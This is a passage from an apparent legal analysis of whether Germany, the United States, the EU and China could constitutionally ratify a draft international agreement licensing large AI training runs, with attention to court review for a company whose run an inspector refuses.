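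The judges held that Germany had transferred sovereign powers to NATO. Nobody in Germany would receive a command, but an outside authority could now decide on the use of weapons from German territory, which only Germany could do before. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), an institution can therefore hold transferred powers even if it cannot take measures with direct legal consequences for individuals. The order on the ESM cites this passage and does not overrule it. Direct legal consequences are enough for a transfer but may not always be necessary.

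The 1984 missile decision would matter if a treaty relied on hardware instead of legal orders. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, though their draft does not adopt this option. If Germany accepted such a switch in its own data centers, a foreign official could end the cancer project without ordering the company to do anything. Under the reasoning of the 1984 decision, accepting the switch would probably still be a transfer.

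The judges also had to explain who had received the power over the missiles. Article 24(1) covers transfers to international organizations, so they wrote that it would not have applied, "at least not directly", if Germany had given the power to the United States as such. They concluded that the president would act as a "special organ of NATO", because Germany had agreed to the missiles only as NATO weapons, for NATO's purposes and subject to its rules on consultation.

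German lawyers still rely on the 1984 decision. In July 2024, the US and German governments announced that the United States would station Tomahawk cruise missiles and other long-range weapons in Germany from 2026. The research service of the Bundestag (2024) used the decision to assess whether parliament should have had a say.

### A statute and a definite program

Only parliament can authorize a transfer, and it must do so by statute. Under Article 24(1), an ordinary majority is enough, even though the statute takes powers away from the authorities that hold them under the Basic Law. Norway requires a three-quarters majority in parliament for some transfers. The Bundestag can accept or reject the treaty but cannot rewrite it.

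The Greens lost the missile case because the Federal Constitutional Court found the necessary authorization in two statutes from 1955, by which West Germany had joined NATO and agreed to the presence of foreign forces. Neither the statutes nor the North Atlantic Treaty specified who could fire nuclear missiles from Germany. The court reasoned that a treaty can set out a program and leave individual steps for later if the program is specific enough for its subject. Weapons and threats change quickly, so detailed rules on defense would soon be obsolete. Parliament would have needed to pass a new statute only if the program changed fundamentally.

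The Federal Constitutional Court was stricter in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) on the Treaty of Lisbon, a major reform of the European Union (EU). It accepted the treaty but objected that some of its rules could later change without new ratification. German law gave parliament too little say over such changes, so Germany could not complete its ratification until parliament had passed a statute giving itself more. Under the judgment, Germany may not grant blanket authorizations, especially for decisions that bind people directly, or let an organization decide the extent of its own powers. Transfers must also be revocable in principle, so that Germany can leave.

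The two judgments are easier to reconcile if the required precision depends on what the organization can do. NATO needed flexibility to defend its members and did not regulate German companies. An international body that issues binding orders to companies is more like the EU than NATO, so parliament would have to describe its powers more precisely.

### Basic rights

The 1974 order is known as Solange I, from the German for "as long as". It concerned a company with a license to export 20,000 tonnes of corn semolina. The company used only part of the license, so it lost a deposit of 17,026.47 marks under the rules of the European Communities, the EU's predecessors. An administrative court in Frankfurt thought those rules violated the Basic Law, although the European Court of Justice, the Communities' own court, had upheld them.

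The Federal Constitutional Court held that German courts could still test European rules against German basic rights as long as the Communities had no comparable catalogue of rights adopted by a parliament. If a rule failed the test, German authorities and courts could not apply it, whatever its status in European law. The exporter still lost, because the court found that the deposit rules violated no basic right.

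In 1986, in Solange II, the Court decided that European protection of rights had become good enough for it to stop testing individual European rules. But in a passage Vranes quotes, the Court wrote that a transfer of power still could not override the principles behind Germany's basic rights.

The draft agreement's coalition has neither a catalogue of rights nor a court for companies, so its position resembles that of the European Communities in 1974. A refusal would affect the German company's freedom to carry on its business and, since the cancer model is partly research, perhaps its freedom of science. Neither right is absolute, and preventing a catastrophe is a strong reason for limiting them. But German courts normally ask whether a restriction is proportionate by comparing its purpose with the burden it imposes, and a court cannot do this if the inspector gives no reasons. The company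 would also need a court that can hear its complaint, a problem that arose in cases about Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic control organization.

### Democratic control and constitutional identity

German voters can also object to a transfer under Article 38 of the Basic Law, which guarantees the right to vote in Bundestag elections. The Federal Constitutional Court reads it as protecting citizens from public authority that they can neither legitimate nor influence. For the EU, the Lisbon judgment therefore requires either that the Bundestag keep tasks of real political importance or that the German government, which answers to it, have decisive influence on European decisions. The more independent power the organization has, the stronger its democratic basis must be, though it need not copy German democracy.

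Article 79(3) sets the outer limit by forbidding any amendment that would affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, including human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court calls this protected core the Basic Law's constitutional identity and reviews whether European decisions respect it. The court named areas in which a democracy especially needs to decide for itself, among them criminal law, the use of force, the public budget, social policy and education.

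Licensing computation is ordinary economic regulation and would probably not affect constitutional identity by itself. The penalties come closer to doing so. If training without permission is a crime, an inspector's refusal helps determine what the state may punish, and the judges want a democratic process to decide that. The Bundestag could reduce this problem by writing the offense itself and stating exactly which refusals trigger it.

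The draft's provisions on force might worry a German court more. They allow members to sabotage or even bomb facilities as a last resort to stop the development of superintelligence, and they commit the other members not to retaliate against such action if it is measured. Germany would not have to take part in an attack. The Bundestag would have to consent to each deployment of German forces, and the Lisbon judgment does not allow even the EU to take over that decision.

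### When Article 23 requires two thirds

Parliament added the present Article 23 in 1992 because many lawyers thought Article 24 was too weak a basis for the EU's growing powers. Transfers to the EU now require a statute and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's state governments. If a transfer changes or supplements the Basic Law in substance, two thirds of the members of each chamber must approve it.

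Parliament can easily get this wrong, as it did with the Unified Patent Court, which European governments created by a separate treaty to decide patent disputes for the participating EU countries. The Bundestag approved the treaty in 2017. Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Constitutional Court voids the German UPCA Ratification Law* (2020) reports that the vote was unanimous, but only about 35 to 38 members were present. A lawyer, Ingve Stjerna, filed a constitutional complaint and won. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020), explains that the act approving the treaty amended the constitution in substance and was void without a two-thirds majority. Teschemacher's *German Law on the Unified Patent Court Agreement null and void* (2020) notes that the judges were divided five to three and that a new vote could cure the defect.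 Parliament approved the treaty again later in 2020, with the necessary majority.

Article 23 also covers organizations that supplement the EU or have close ties to it, so it applied to the patent court even though the court is not an EU institution. The Federal Constitutional Court has no single test for whether an organization has such a relationship to the EU. It considers whether EU law provides for the project, whether EU institutions take part, whether only EU states may join, and whether the project's purpose belongs to an EU policy area. It also considers whether governments chose a separate treaty because they lacked the majorities for EU legislation.

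Most of this suggests that Article 23 does not apply to the draft agreement, which is open to all states and which the United States and China would lead. Only its subject overlaps with EU policy. An ordinary majority under Article 24(1) should therefore be enough. Oddly, this means Germany could give power over its companies to a council of the United States and China more easily than to a European patent court. The answer might change if the EU joined or if its officials helped run the licensing. A cautious government would seek a two-thirds majority anyway, because wrongly relying on an ordinary majority would make the whole approval void. In the Bundestag elected in 2025, two thirds is 420 votes, slightly more than the number of seats the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens won together.

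### What collective security adds

Article 24(2) allows Germany to join a "system of mutual collective security" to keep the peace, and to accept limits on its sovereign powers for that purpose. The Lisbon judgment mentions the United Nations and NATO as examples. The judges in the missile case did not need to decide whether NATO qualified, because they relied on Article 24(1).

Supporters of a moratorium could argue that it is also a collective security system, because its members would promise not to build something that could kill everyone and an organization would check that they kept the promise. But members of such a system normally also owe each other protection. In a 1994 judgment on sending German forces abroad, the Federal Constitutional Court said that a collective security system obliges each member to keep the peace and gives each member security. The draft contains no duty to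 defend a member attacked by another state, and it allows attacks on members' data centers.

Article 24(2) refers to limiting sovereign powers, not to transferring them. If it applied, it would suit a promise by Germany not to permit large training runs, but an inspector who gives binding orders to a company would still need a basis in Article 24(1).

### Whether Germany could join without the European Union

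Germany may also have lost the right to make such a treaty alone. Under the EU's founding treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement to the extent that it could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. This principle goes back to a 1971 judgment on the working conditions of truck crews, in which the European Court of Justice held that once member states had adopted common rules, they could no longer make agreements with outsiders that affected them.

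The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets common rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Companies that put these models on the European market must document them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft agreement's Strict Threshold. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks. The EU would therefore be regulating the sale of models that Germany had promised not to let anyone train.

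Germany could reply that the draft agreement covers permission to train, whereas the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This is a fair reading of the Act, but it may not be enough. The Court of Justice considers whether EU rules already largely cover an area, as well as whether two texts contradict each other, and refusing permission to train a model would also keep it off the market that the EU wanted to regulate.

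Germany could also argue from national security, which the EU's treaties leave to the member states. A treaty to prevent human extinction has a security purpose. However, the Court of Justice has held that a state cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security, and the refused run is a commercial medical project. The cancer model is probably too specialized to count as a general-purpose model, but EU rules on medical software would apply to it.

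Recent practice suggests that governments regard AI treaties as largely a matter for the EU. In September 2024, the EU itself signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, instead of leaving this to its member states. A moratorium mixes market regulation with security, so the EU and its member states would most likely both join. The drafters would have to change their text to allow this, since it refers only to states. The EU is already a party to the Montreal Protocol, which shows that such an arrangement is possible. If the drafters refused, the EU could authorize its members to join on its behalf, as it has done for labor conventions that only states can ratify.

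If the EU joined the agreement, *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) would also limit delegation. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies for the cost of imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it could supervise, but not discretion so wide that it amounted to making policy. It also could not exempt the two bodies from duties that bound the High Authority itself, such as giving reasons for decisions.

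The Court of Justice relaxed this rule somewhat in 2014, when it allowed an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. Unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, the agency was a public body that EU legislation had created. The legislation also specified when the agency could act, whom it had to consult and how long a ban could last, and courts could review its decisions.

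Neither judgment was about an international organization. The Court of Justice came closer in a 1977 opinion on a planned fund for barges on the Rhine. The fund's rules were so precise that they conferred only executive powers, so the Court did not decide whether the Community could give discretionary powers to an international body. It did object to other parts of the plan. If the same principles apply to an AI treaty, an inspector could check the training code against a list of approved techniques, but a power to refuse any run for any reason would be much harder to defend. The *Meroni* rule limits what EU institutions may delegate, so if Germany joined alone, the company would have to rely on the similar requirements of the Basic Law.

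### The draft agreement and the refused company

Suppose Germany has ratified the draft unchanged, with a statute that makes an inspector's refusal binding, and the Chinese inspector refuses the cancer model. The company's best argument is that Article 24(1) does not cover this power. The coalition is probably an international organization, since it has a permanent staff and council. But the draft gives the decision to inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC", so Germany appears to have transferred the power to two foreign states.

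The government would answer that the inspectors are special organs of the coalition, just as the American president was a special organ of NATO. The comparison is weak because NATO's purposes, joint plans and consultation rules limited the president's decision, while the draft sets no limits on an inspector's reasons for refusing. The draft also describes the American and Chinese inspections as part of each country's own effort to check on the other. The drafters could largely solve this by having the coalition employ the inspectors, or at least by stating that inspectors act in the coalition's name and only for the treaty's purposes.

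Germany's lack of a seat on the Executive Council is a separate difficulty. The company would point to the Lisbon judgment, which describes German membership in organizations like the United Nations as a commitment "on equal terms". The government has a good reply in the missile decision, where the judges accepted that the United States, as the alliance's nuclear superpower, could decide without a German veto. The United States and China have a lead in AI comparable to the American lead in nuclear weapons. China's lack of democracy is not decisive either, since Germany already accepts a Chinese veto in the United Nations Security Council.

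But Germany had a right to be consulted about the missiles. The judges expressly left open whether a transfer would be valid if Germany had no influence at all, or if the organization treated it worse than similar states. Under the draft, Germany could raise disputes, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. None of this would give it a say in whether a particular training run is refused. A duty to consult the host government before refusing would bring the draft closer to what the judges accepted in 1984.

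The amendment procedure is harder to defend. Under Article XIV of the draft, amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on them. The United States and China could therefore give the coalition new powers over German companies, or rewrite its structure, without asking the Bundestag. This is very close to letting the coalition decide on its own powers, which the Lisbon judgment prohibits. The revised ESM treaty offers a simple alternative. The fund's governors can change certain lending criteria, but the changes take effect only after the member states have completed their national procedures.

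The Director-General's power to change thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, has a better chance. As with NATO's weapons, the subject changes too quickly for fixed rules. Lowering the Strict Threshold only to keep pace with more efficient training would carry out the program that parliament approved. But the draft does not limit the power to such cases. It requires only a "security risk", and it also lets the Director-General change the boundaries of prohibited research. An immediate ban on a new field of research would be hard to justify as a detail of the program that parliament approved.

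Scher and colleagues would let a state withdraw after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The members could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence. Germany would keep the legal right to leave, which the Lisbon judgment requires in principle. German judges have not had to decide whether a country still has that right in practice if it must dismantle an industry to use it.

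If the company wins on any of these points, German authorities are not allowed to enforce the refusal, but Germany remains bound by the treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court tries to avoid this situation by hearing complaints after parliament has approved a treaty but before it takes effect. The federal president customarily waits for the ruling before signing the statute. The patent court case took nearly three years, which would be a long delay for a treaty that governments had adopted in a hurry.

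The company's larger run, of 3 x 10^24 FLOP, needs a carve-out from the Director-General, who is an official of the coalition. If the Director-General refuses, an international organization has made the decision, as Article 24(1) requires. Germany could therefore defend that refusal more easily than the Chinese inspector's refusal of the smaller run.

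## A court for the company that is refused

Suppose Germany corrects these faults, so that the coalition employs its own inspectors and the Bundestag has approved their powers in a proper statute. The company could still object that it has nowhere to appeal. The need for an appeal is a separate limit on international approval, because a legislature may transfer a power lawfully and still leave the people affected without access to a court.

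### Why the company cannot simply sue

When a national ministry refuses a license, the applicant can usually take the ministry to court. International organizations, however, normally have immunity, which prevents national courts from hearing claims against them. Their founding treaties grant it because an organization of many states could not work well if each state's judges could overrule it. In an order on patents, the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) cited immunity as the reason it cannot reverse such organizations' acts.

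American law protects international organizations slightly less. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court held that people may sue them over commercial activities, as they may sue foreign governments. This would not help the company, because refusing permission for a training run is a governmental act. For the same reason, China's immunity as a state would probably block a lawsuit over its inspector's refusal.

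The company could sue its own government instead. If a German ministry denied the license, a German court could review the denial. But if the statute obliged the ministry to follow every refusal by the inspector, the court could check little more than whether the inspector had refused. The company needs a court that can examine the inspector's reasons.

### The Eurocontrol decisions

Article 19(4) of the Basic Law guarantees access to a court for anyone whose rights have been violated by public authority. In *Eurocontrol I* (1981), the Federal Constitutional Court considered whether this guarantee covers an international organization. Eurocontrol, based in Brussels, organized air traffic services above 7,500 metres for several European countries and charged aircraft operators for them. It also collected the charges for Germany's lower airspace. Some holiday airlines objected to their bills,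 but the German administrative courts ruled that only Belgian courts could hear the dispute.

The Federal Constitutional Court agreed, because Article 19(4) protects people only against German public authority. Eurocontrol had authority of its own, even though Germany had helped create it. An international body can hardly act in Germany without some German cooperation, so if cooperation made its authority German, almost no authority would count as international. German courts also had no duty to step in where an organization's legal protection fell short of German standards, or even where parliament had transferred powers incorrectly. The judges feared that uneven protection across member states could hamper an organization's work.

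A company in this position must rely on Article 24(1), which permits transfers of sovereign powers. The judges held that the article does not let parliament damage the constitution's basic structure, which includes effective protection by courts. A transfer might therefore be invalid if the organization's design impaired that protection. The organization does not have to copy the German system, because if Germany insisted on its own rules, it would often be "incapable of making treaties" of this kind.

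Eurocontrol passed this test even though its founding treaty had no rules on appeals against charges. Related documents showed clearly enough that Belgian courts had jurisdiction, and a commercial court in Brussels had already examined such disputes thoroughly. The judges thought a company could reasonably be expected to go to court in another Western European country. In a second Eurocontrol decision later in 1981, they accepted an international tribunal, the International Labour Organization's, for the agency's disputes with its staff.

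Supporters of the draft agreement could therefore argue that the treaty itself need not provide for an appeal, and that the appeal need not be heard in Germany. But some court must be available, and the judges had no serious doubts about the Belgian courts. If the treaty sent the cancer company to a Chinese court, the judges would have to consider whether that court was independent of the government whose inspector had refused the company.

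The flight companies could also withhold payment and wait to be sued, because Eurocontrol had to go to court to enforce its bills. An AI company refused a license for some work would have to find a court itself, and it could not use its chips for that work in the meantime.

### What the European Patent Office case requires

The 2022 order gives a much fuller account of the protection an organization must provide. The European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents for an organization that then had 38 member states. Companies that lose a patent there can go to its Boards of Appeal. Several companies that had lost before these boards complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the boards were neither independent nor fair. The oldest of the five cases dated from 2010 and took about twelve years to decide.

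The judges dismissed all five complaints because nobody can challenge an international organization's act directly by constitutional complaint. The companies should have complained about the German government and the Bundestag, which have a duty to ensure that the organization meets a minimum standard. The judge in charge had warned the companies in 2018 that the law might have changed, but they did not rewrite their complaints.

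The Federal Constitutional Court still set out the standard an organization must meet. People must be able to challenge its acts before an independent body that can examine both the facts and the law. The procedure must be fair and give them a proper hearing, they must be free to choose a competent lawyer, and the body must be able to impose effective sanctions for violations. One level of appeal is enough. Judges may serve fixed, renewable terms, which German judges normally do not. A court considers the system as a whole, so a system with one weak feature may still meet the standard.

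The requirements for reasons and deadlines are less clear. The Basic Law does not require reasons for a judgment that nobody can appeal. However, the judges interpreted the minimum in light of the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which require courts to give reasons and decide within a reasonable time. These rules concern a tribunal's judgments, not an inspector's refusal, but a tribunal could hardly review a refusal effectively if the inspector had never explained it.

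The order is most specific about independence. Until 2016, the head of the boards was also a vice-president of the EPO and had to follow its president's instructions, although the boards reviewed the EPO's decisions. The president also proposed the boards' members for five-year terms, gave an opinion on their reappointment and could propose disciplinary action against them. The judges thought there were some arguments that this arrangement fell below the minimum standard. A reform in 2016 put the boards in a separate unit, whose president answers only to the council of member states, and the judges found that the system now met the standard.

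German institutions have wide discretion in how they respond to a failing organization, and they breach their duty only if they do nothing or take clearly inadequate measures. An isolated mistake by the organization does not invalidate Germany's approval of the treaty, though a structural defect can. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's official press summary, *Constitutional complaints challenging the European Patent Office's system of appeal inadmissible* (2023), acts that fall below the minimum do not apply in Germany, and companies based outside the EU cannot invoke the Basic Law's fundamental rights in such a complaint. An American company with a data center in Frankfurt might therefore have to rely on a German subsidiary to make the argument.

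The cancer company would have a better case than the patent owners, who were criticizing an appeal system that existed and had improved. The draft agreement gives a refused company no appeal. Because this defect is structural and present from the first day, the company could use it to challenge the statute approving the treaty before any inspector had refused anything.

### The trade panels in the United States

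Article III of the United States Constitution gives the federal judicial power to courts whose judges have life tenure. Due process usually requires a fair hearing. The panels that review American trade duties provide the closest test of how far Congress may replace those courts with an international body.

The United States can impose extra duties on imports that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices or that foreign governments subsidize. The Commerce Department decides whether either has happened, and the International Trade Commission (ITC) decides whether it harms or threatens an American industry. Importers and competitors can normally challenge these decisions in the Court of International Trade. Since a 1988 agreement with Canada, they have been able to ask for a panel instead, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) extended the system to Mexico.

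The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* (1998) describes how the panels work. Each government chooses two of the five panelists, and the two governments agree on the fifth or draw lots to decide which of them chooses. The panel applies the importing country's law, as a court there would. It can uphold the agency's decision or send it back. If it sends back an American agency's decision, the agency must act consistently with the panel's ruling. No American court can review the result. A government can appeal to an international committee, but only on narrow grounds, such as that a panelist committed misconduct or that the panel manifestly exceeded its powers.

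Critics argued that Congress could not take these cases from an Article III court and give them to a lesser tribunal, and that due process required some access to a judge. They also raised the Appointments Clause objection that the American company would make against the Chinese inspector. Defenders replied that Congress had created the right to have these duties imposed, so it could also decide who heard disputes about them. They compared the panels to the claims tribunals the United States had long accepted. The Congressional Research Service reports that most constitutional scholars who examined the plan thought it sound. But the scholars disagreed about whether Congress could remove all judicial review, so Congress allowed constitutional challenges to the system in the D.C. Circuit, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court.

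Nobody has obtained a ruling on the merits that way. A court dismissed the first suit in 1993 because the plaintiffs had filed it in the wrong court. American lumber producers sued in 1994 but dropped the suit after Washington and Ottawa began talks. In 1997, the D.C. Circuit dismissed a third suit because the plaintiff, an association that had not taken part in any panel case, could not show that the system had harmed its members. But the judges said that a law excluding all review of constitutional claims "would certainly raise serious due process concerns."

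The lumber producers came closest, in the D.C. Circuit's *Coalition for Fair Lumber Imports, Executive Committee v. United States of America* (2006). In 2002, the United States had put duties on Canadian softwood lumber after the ITC found that the imports threatened American producers. A panel disagreed, and in August 2004 it instructed the ITC to find that the evidence showed no threat. The ITC did so ten days later. The producers sued under Article III, the Due Process Clause and the Appointments Clause. After oral argument, the two governments settled the dispute and the United States revoked the duties. The statute allows a constitutional challenge only "regarding a determination", and no determination remained, so the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case. Two of the three judges, Randolph and Edwards, had decided the methyl bromide case less than four months earlier.

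Congress had also prepared for the possibility that a court would strike down the agencies' duty to follow the panels. In that case, under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review in countervailing duty and antidumping* (2024), the president may accept a panel's decision "as a whole", and the agency must then carry it out. The clause is still law, although a newer agreement with Canada and Mexico has replaced NAFTA. It is useful to treaty drafters because it makes an American official responsible for the decision. It protects companies less well, because no court can review what the president or the agency does under it. President Ronald Reagan also weakened the president's role by issuing an order that accepted all future panel decisions in advance, in case the clause ever took effect. As of 1998, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that a later president had withdrawn that order.

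The government could therefore cite almost four decades of the panels' use as evidence of what Congress will accept, but they are weak evidence for a refusal without appeal. No American company has a constitutional right to have the government tax its competitors' imports, whereas the cancer company wants to use its own computers. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court narrowed the class of disputes that Congress may move out of the courts but still treated tariffs as part of it. The panels also give losing companies much of what a court would, including a decision under American law by people whom both governments chose, while the draft would remove the court without providing a panel.

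### Licensing as a restraint on speech

The company could also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech entitles it to a court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that an American licensing scheme for AI models could be a prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Scher also co-wrote the draft agreement, which appeared two months later.

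In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. The courts were sympathetic because he used the code to communicate with other researchers, but the case produced no binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, because these are instructions to a machine.

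This would be of limited help to the company, because a refusal only stops it from running its code on 800 chips and still lets it publish that code. Courts have often upheld rules about what software does, and a FLOP limit applies regardless of the ideas the code expresses. The draft's list of approved techniques is more vulnerable to challenge, because an inspector has to read the code and may reject it for the method it uses. The draft's separate limits on AI research are more vulnerable still. If they stopped people from publishing their findings, the government would probably have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

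If a court did treat the license as a restraint on speech, the scheme would need four safeguards, according to Mark and Scher. It must have clear standards for approving or denying a license. Officials must decide promptly. A company must be able to challenge a denial in court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying the denial. Much of this comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's procedure for censoring films before they were shown.

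Mark and Scher overstate the exception when they add that a scheme does not need these safeguards if it ignores the content of speech and regulates only its time, place and manner. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the case they cite, the Supreme Court excused a permit rule for events in parks from *Freedman*'s special procedures, but it still expected clear standards and effective review by a court. An unexplained refusal by the Chinese inspector would have trouble meeting even these lighter requirements.

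Due process would give the company a similar claim to notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker, but only if the refusal took away something it was legally entitled to. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has such an entitlement before its model exists, though money already spent on preparation might help create one. They cite the case of a lecturer whose university did not renew his one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he was not owed a hearing, because he had hoped for a new contract but had no right to one.

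If the draft's lack of standards lets an inspector refuse for any reason, the company can hardly say it was entitled to approval, which weakens its due process claim. The same discretion strengthens its First Amendment claim, because courts distrust officials who can license speech as they please.

A pause order is easier to challenge on due process grounds than a refusal, since the company already has permission and loses it during the run. Mark and Scher compare this to a case in which Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident without first considering whether they might be at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing on that question before the suspension. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards, as in a 1908 case in which Chicago seized spoiled food. The Technical Body could probably stop a dangerous run at once if the company got a prompt hearing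 afterwards.

### A minimum for an international licensing body

The German and American requirements overlap enough for one set of procedures to meet most of them. The American column lists the requirements that would apply if a court accepted the company's free speech or due process claim.

| Safeguard | Germany | United States | The draft's rules for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds for refusal | Needed to judge whether a refusal is proportionate | Clear standards | None |
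| Written reasons | Needed in practice for an effective appeal | Needed in practice for court review | Not required |
| Deadline | Reasonable time | Prompt decision | Training waits until both inspectors sign |
| Hearing | Required | Required | The state reports the run, and the company has no appeal |
| Independent tribunal | May be foreign or international | Impartial decision maker, and a court for constitutional claims | Dispute procedure is for states |
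| Burden of proof | Not part of the stated minimum | On the government, if the license restrains speech | Inspector need not prove anything |

The dispute procedure is the draft's closest equivalent to an appeal, but a company cannot start it. Germany could take up the cancer company's case, as Mexico did for Medellín in The Hague, but it would be pursuing its own claim and could drop it to protect some other interest. The lumber producers, unlike the cancer company, had a lawsuit of their own, but it ended when two governments settled. Scher and colleagues consider how governments might abuse the powers that a halt requires. They suggest safeguards such as multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency, but their examples do not include a court.

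The right to answer an inspector matters more here than for an ordinary license. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel training method in a company's code as evidence of forbidden research. A refusal on that ground is close to an accusation, and the company might have an innocent explanation, such as having adapted the method from medical imaging.

Supporters of a halt might object that written reasons would be dangerous. If an inspector explained which part of the code came too close to superintelligence, the company would learn something the agreement is meant to suppress. A tribunal could reduce this risk by hearing the evidence in closed session and publishing only a summary. But it could not rely on the inspector's technical evidence alone. The Federal Constitutional Court cites European case law under which parties must be able to comment effectively on evidence, particularly in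 technical fields that judges do not know well, so the company's lawyers or an expert with security clearance would have to see the full reasons.

The tribunal could be small. Judging by the reformed patent boards, its members should have fixed terms and should not depend on the Director-General for appointment, renewal or discipline. One level of appeal would be enough for Germany. The American company would probably also need access to an American court for its constitutional claims, and Congress preserved that access even for the trade panels.

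Appeals need not make the agreement less safe, because a refusal could stay in force during the appeal. *Freedman* allows a restraint of this kind for a short, fixed period. The earlier draft treaty's thirty-day limit for a first decision was not fixed, because the agency could extend it. Even with firm deadlines for the inspectors and the tribunal, review would delay the cancer model, which needs only about a week of computing, but the company would know when the delay would end.

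## What Chinese law says about outside approval

No Chinese court reviews statutes or treaties against the constitution, so a Chinese company could not ask judges to set a statute aside, as the German and American companies could. Evidence on whether China could accept an American inspector's refusal therefore has to come from its legislation, its record under other treaties and its official statements on sovereignty.

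China's Supreme People's Court once came close to enforcing the constitution directly. In 2001, it told a court in Shandong province that a woman could claim damages from a schoolmate who had used her name and exam results to take her place at a college. It held that the schoolmate had violated her constitutional right to education. The Supreme People's Court withdrew that ruling in 2008, and since 2016 its drafting rules for civil judgments have forbidden judges to cite the constitution as the basis of a decision.

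### Who interprets the Constitution

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, has nearly 3,000 deputies and usually meets once a year. A Standing Committee of about 170 members acts for it the rest of the time. The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify treaties. It also interprets the Constitution and supervises its enforcement, according to UN Women's *Constitution of the People’s Republic of China 1982, as amended to 2018*. The same body would therefore decide whether to ratify the draft agreement and whether it was constitutional.

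The Standing Committee carries out constitutional reviews, mainly of documents that other bodies issue. *China to intensify legal review* (Cao, 2025) describes plans for closer checks on administrative regulations and judicial interpretations. Under the Legislation Law, a company may suggest that the Standing Committee examine a regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet, but the company has no similar right to challenge a statute or the ratification of a treaty.

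The Constitution deals with sovereignty mostly in its preamble, which lists five principles that China follows in foreign policy, including respect for sovereignty and "non-interference in each other's internal affairs" (NPC Observer's translation, *Constitution of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Article 5 forbids laws and regulations that contravene the Constitution but does not mention treaties. No article ranks treaties against statutes. No article permits or forbids a transfer of powers to an international body either, so China has no equivalent of Article 24 of the German Basic Law.

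A lawyer could still argue that the constitution's opening articles prohibit outside approval. Under Article 2, all power belongs to the people, who exercise state power through the people's congresses. Under Article 3, those congresses create the state's administrative organs and oversee them. The argument would be that deciding who may train an AI model is an administrative power, and that a treaty making the American inspector's refusal binding in China would be unconstitutional because the inspector answers to no people's congress.

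The wording of Article 3 covers only organs of the Chinese state, but this argument applies it to everyone who exercises public power in China. The treaty's supporters would add that the Standing Committee, which is part of the National People's Congress (NPC), had itself agreed to the inspector's role. If doubts remained, two thirds of the NPC's deputies could amend any article of the Constitution. In 2018, the deputies voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidency's two-term limit.

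### The treaty laws

The NPC Standing Committee's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) sets out the ordinary procedure. The State Council concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee decides whether to ratify the important ones, including those on territory and extradition and any with "stipulations inconsistent with the laws" of China. Chinese lawmakers evidently expected the country to join treaties that conflicted with its statutes, and they required the Standing Committee's consent as a safeguard. The law does not restrict which powers a treaty may give away. Withdrawal follows the same procedure as joining, so the Standing Committee could later take China out of the draft agreement without consulting the full NPC.

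State Council regulations have supplied the details of the treaty procedure law since January 2023. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), schedules 34 bills for review, none of which revises that law. It lists legislation on the healthy development of AI only among projects for further study and drafting.

The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 is more restrictive. Under Article 30, treaties "shall not contravene the Constitution" (Xinhua, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, calls this the first explicit recognition in a Chinese statute that the Constitution ranks above treaties, and argues that it gives the Standing Committee a new legal basis for constitutional review. But to find the draft agreement unconstitutional, a reviewer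 would still need a constitutional rule that it breaks, and the Constitution has no clear rule about transferring powers.

Article 31 would be more useful to a Chinese official who wanted to resist a refusal. It forbids applying a treaty in a way that would undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests, even after China has ratified it. *China's Foreign Relations Law* (Rudolf, 2023) considers this the law's most worrying provision, because the terms are vague and the government's idea of harm may change over time. Article 31 would not excuse China internationally, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, does not let a state justify a breach by pointing to its own law.

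Under Article 35, a decision made outside China can bind a Chinese company. When the United Nations Security Council adopts binding sanctions, the foreign ministry publishes them in a notice, and every organization and individual in China must then comply. The NPC does not vote on each resolution. A treaty's supporters could propose the same procedure for training runs, with a ministry publishing each refusal. However, China can veto a Security Council resolution, and the draft agreement would give it no such power over the American inspector's refusal.

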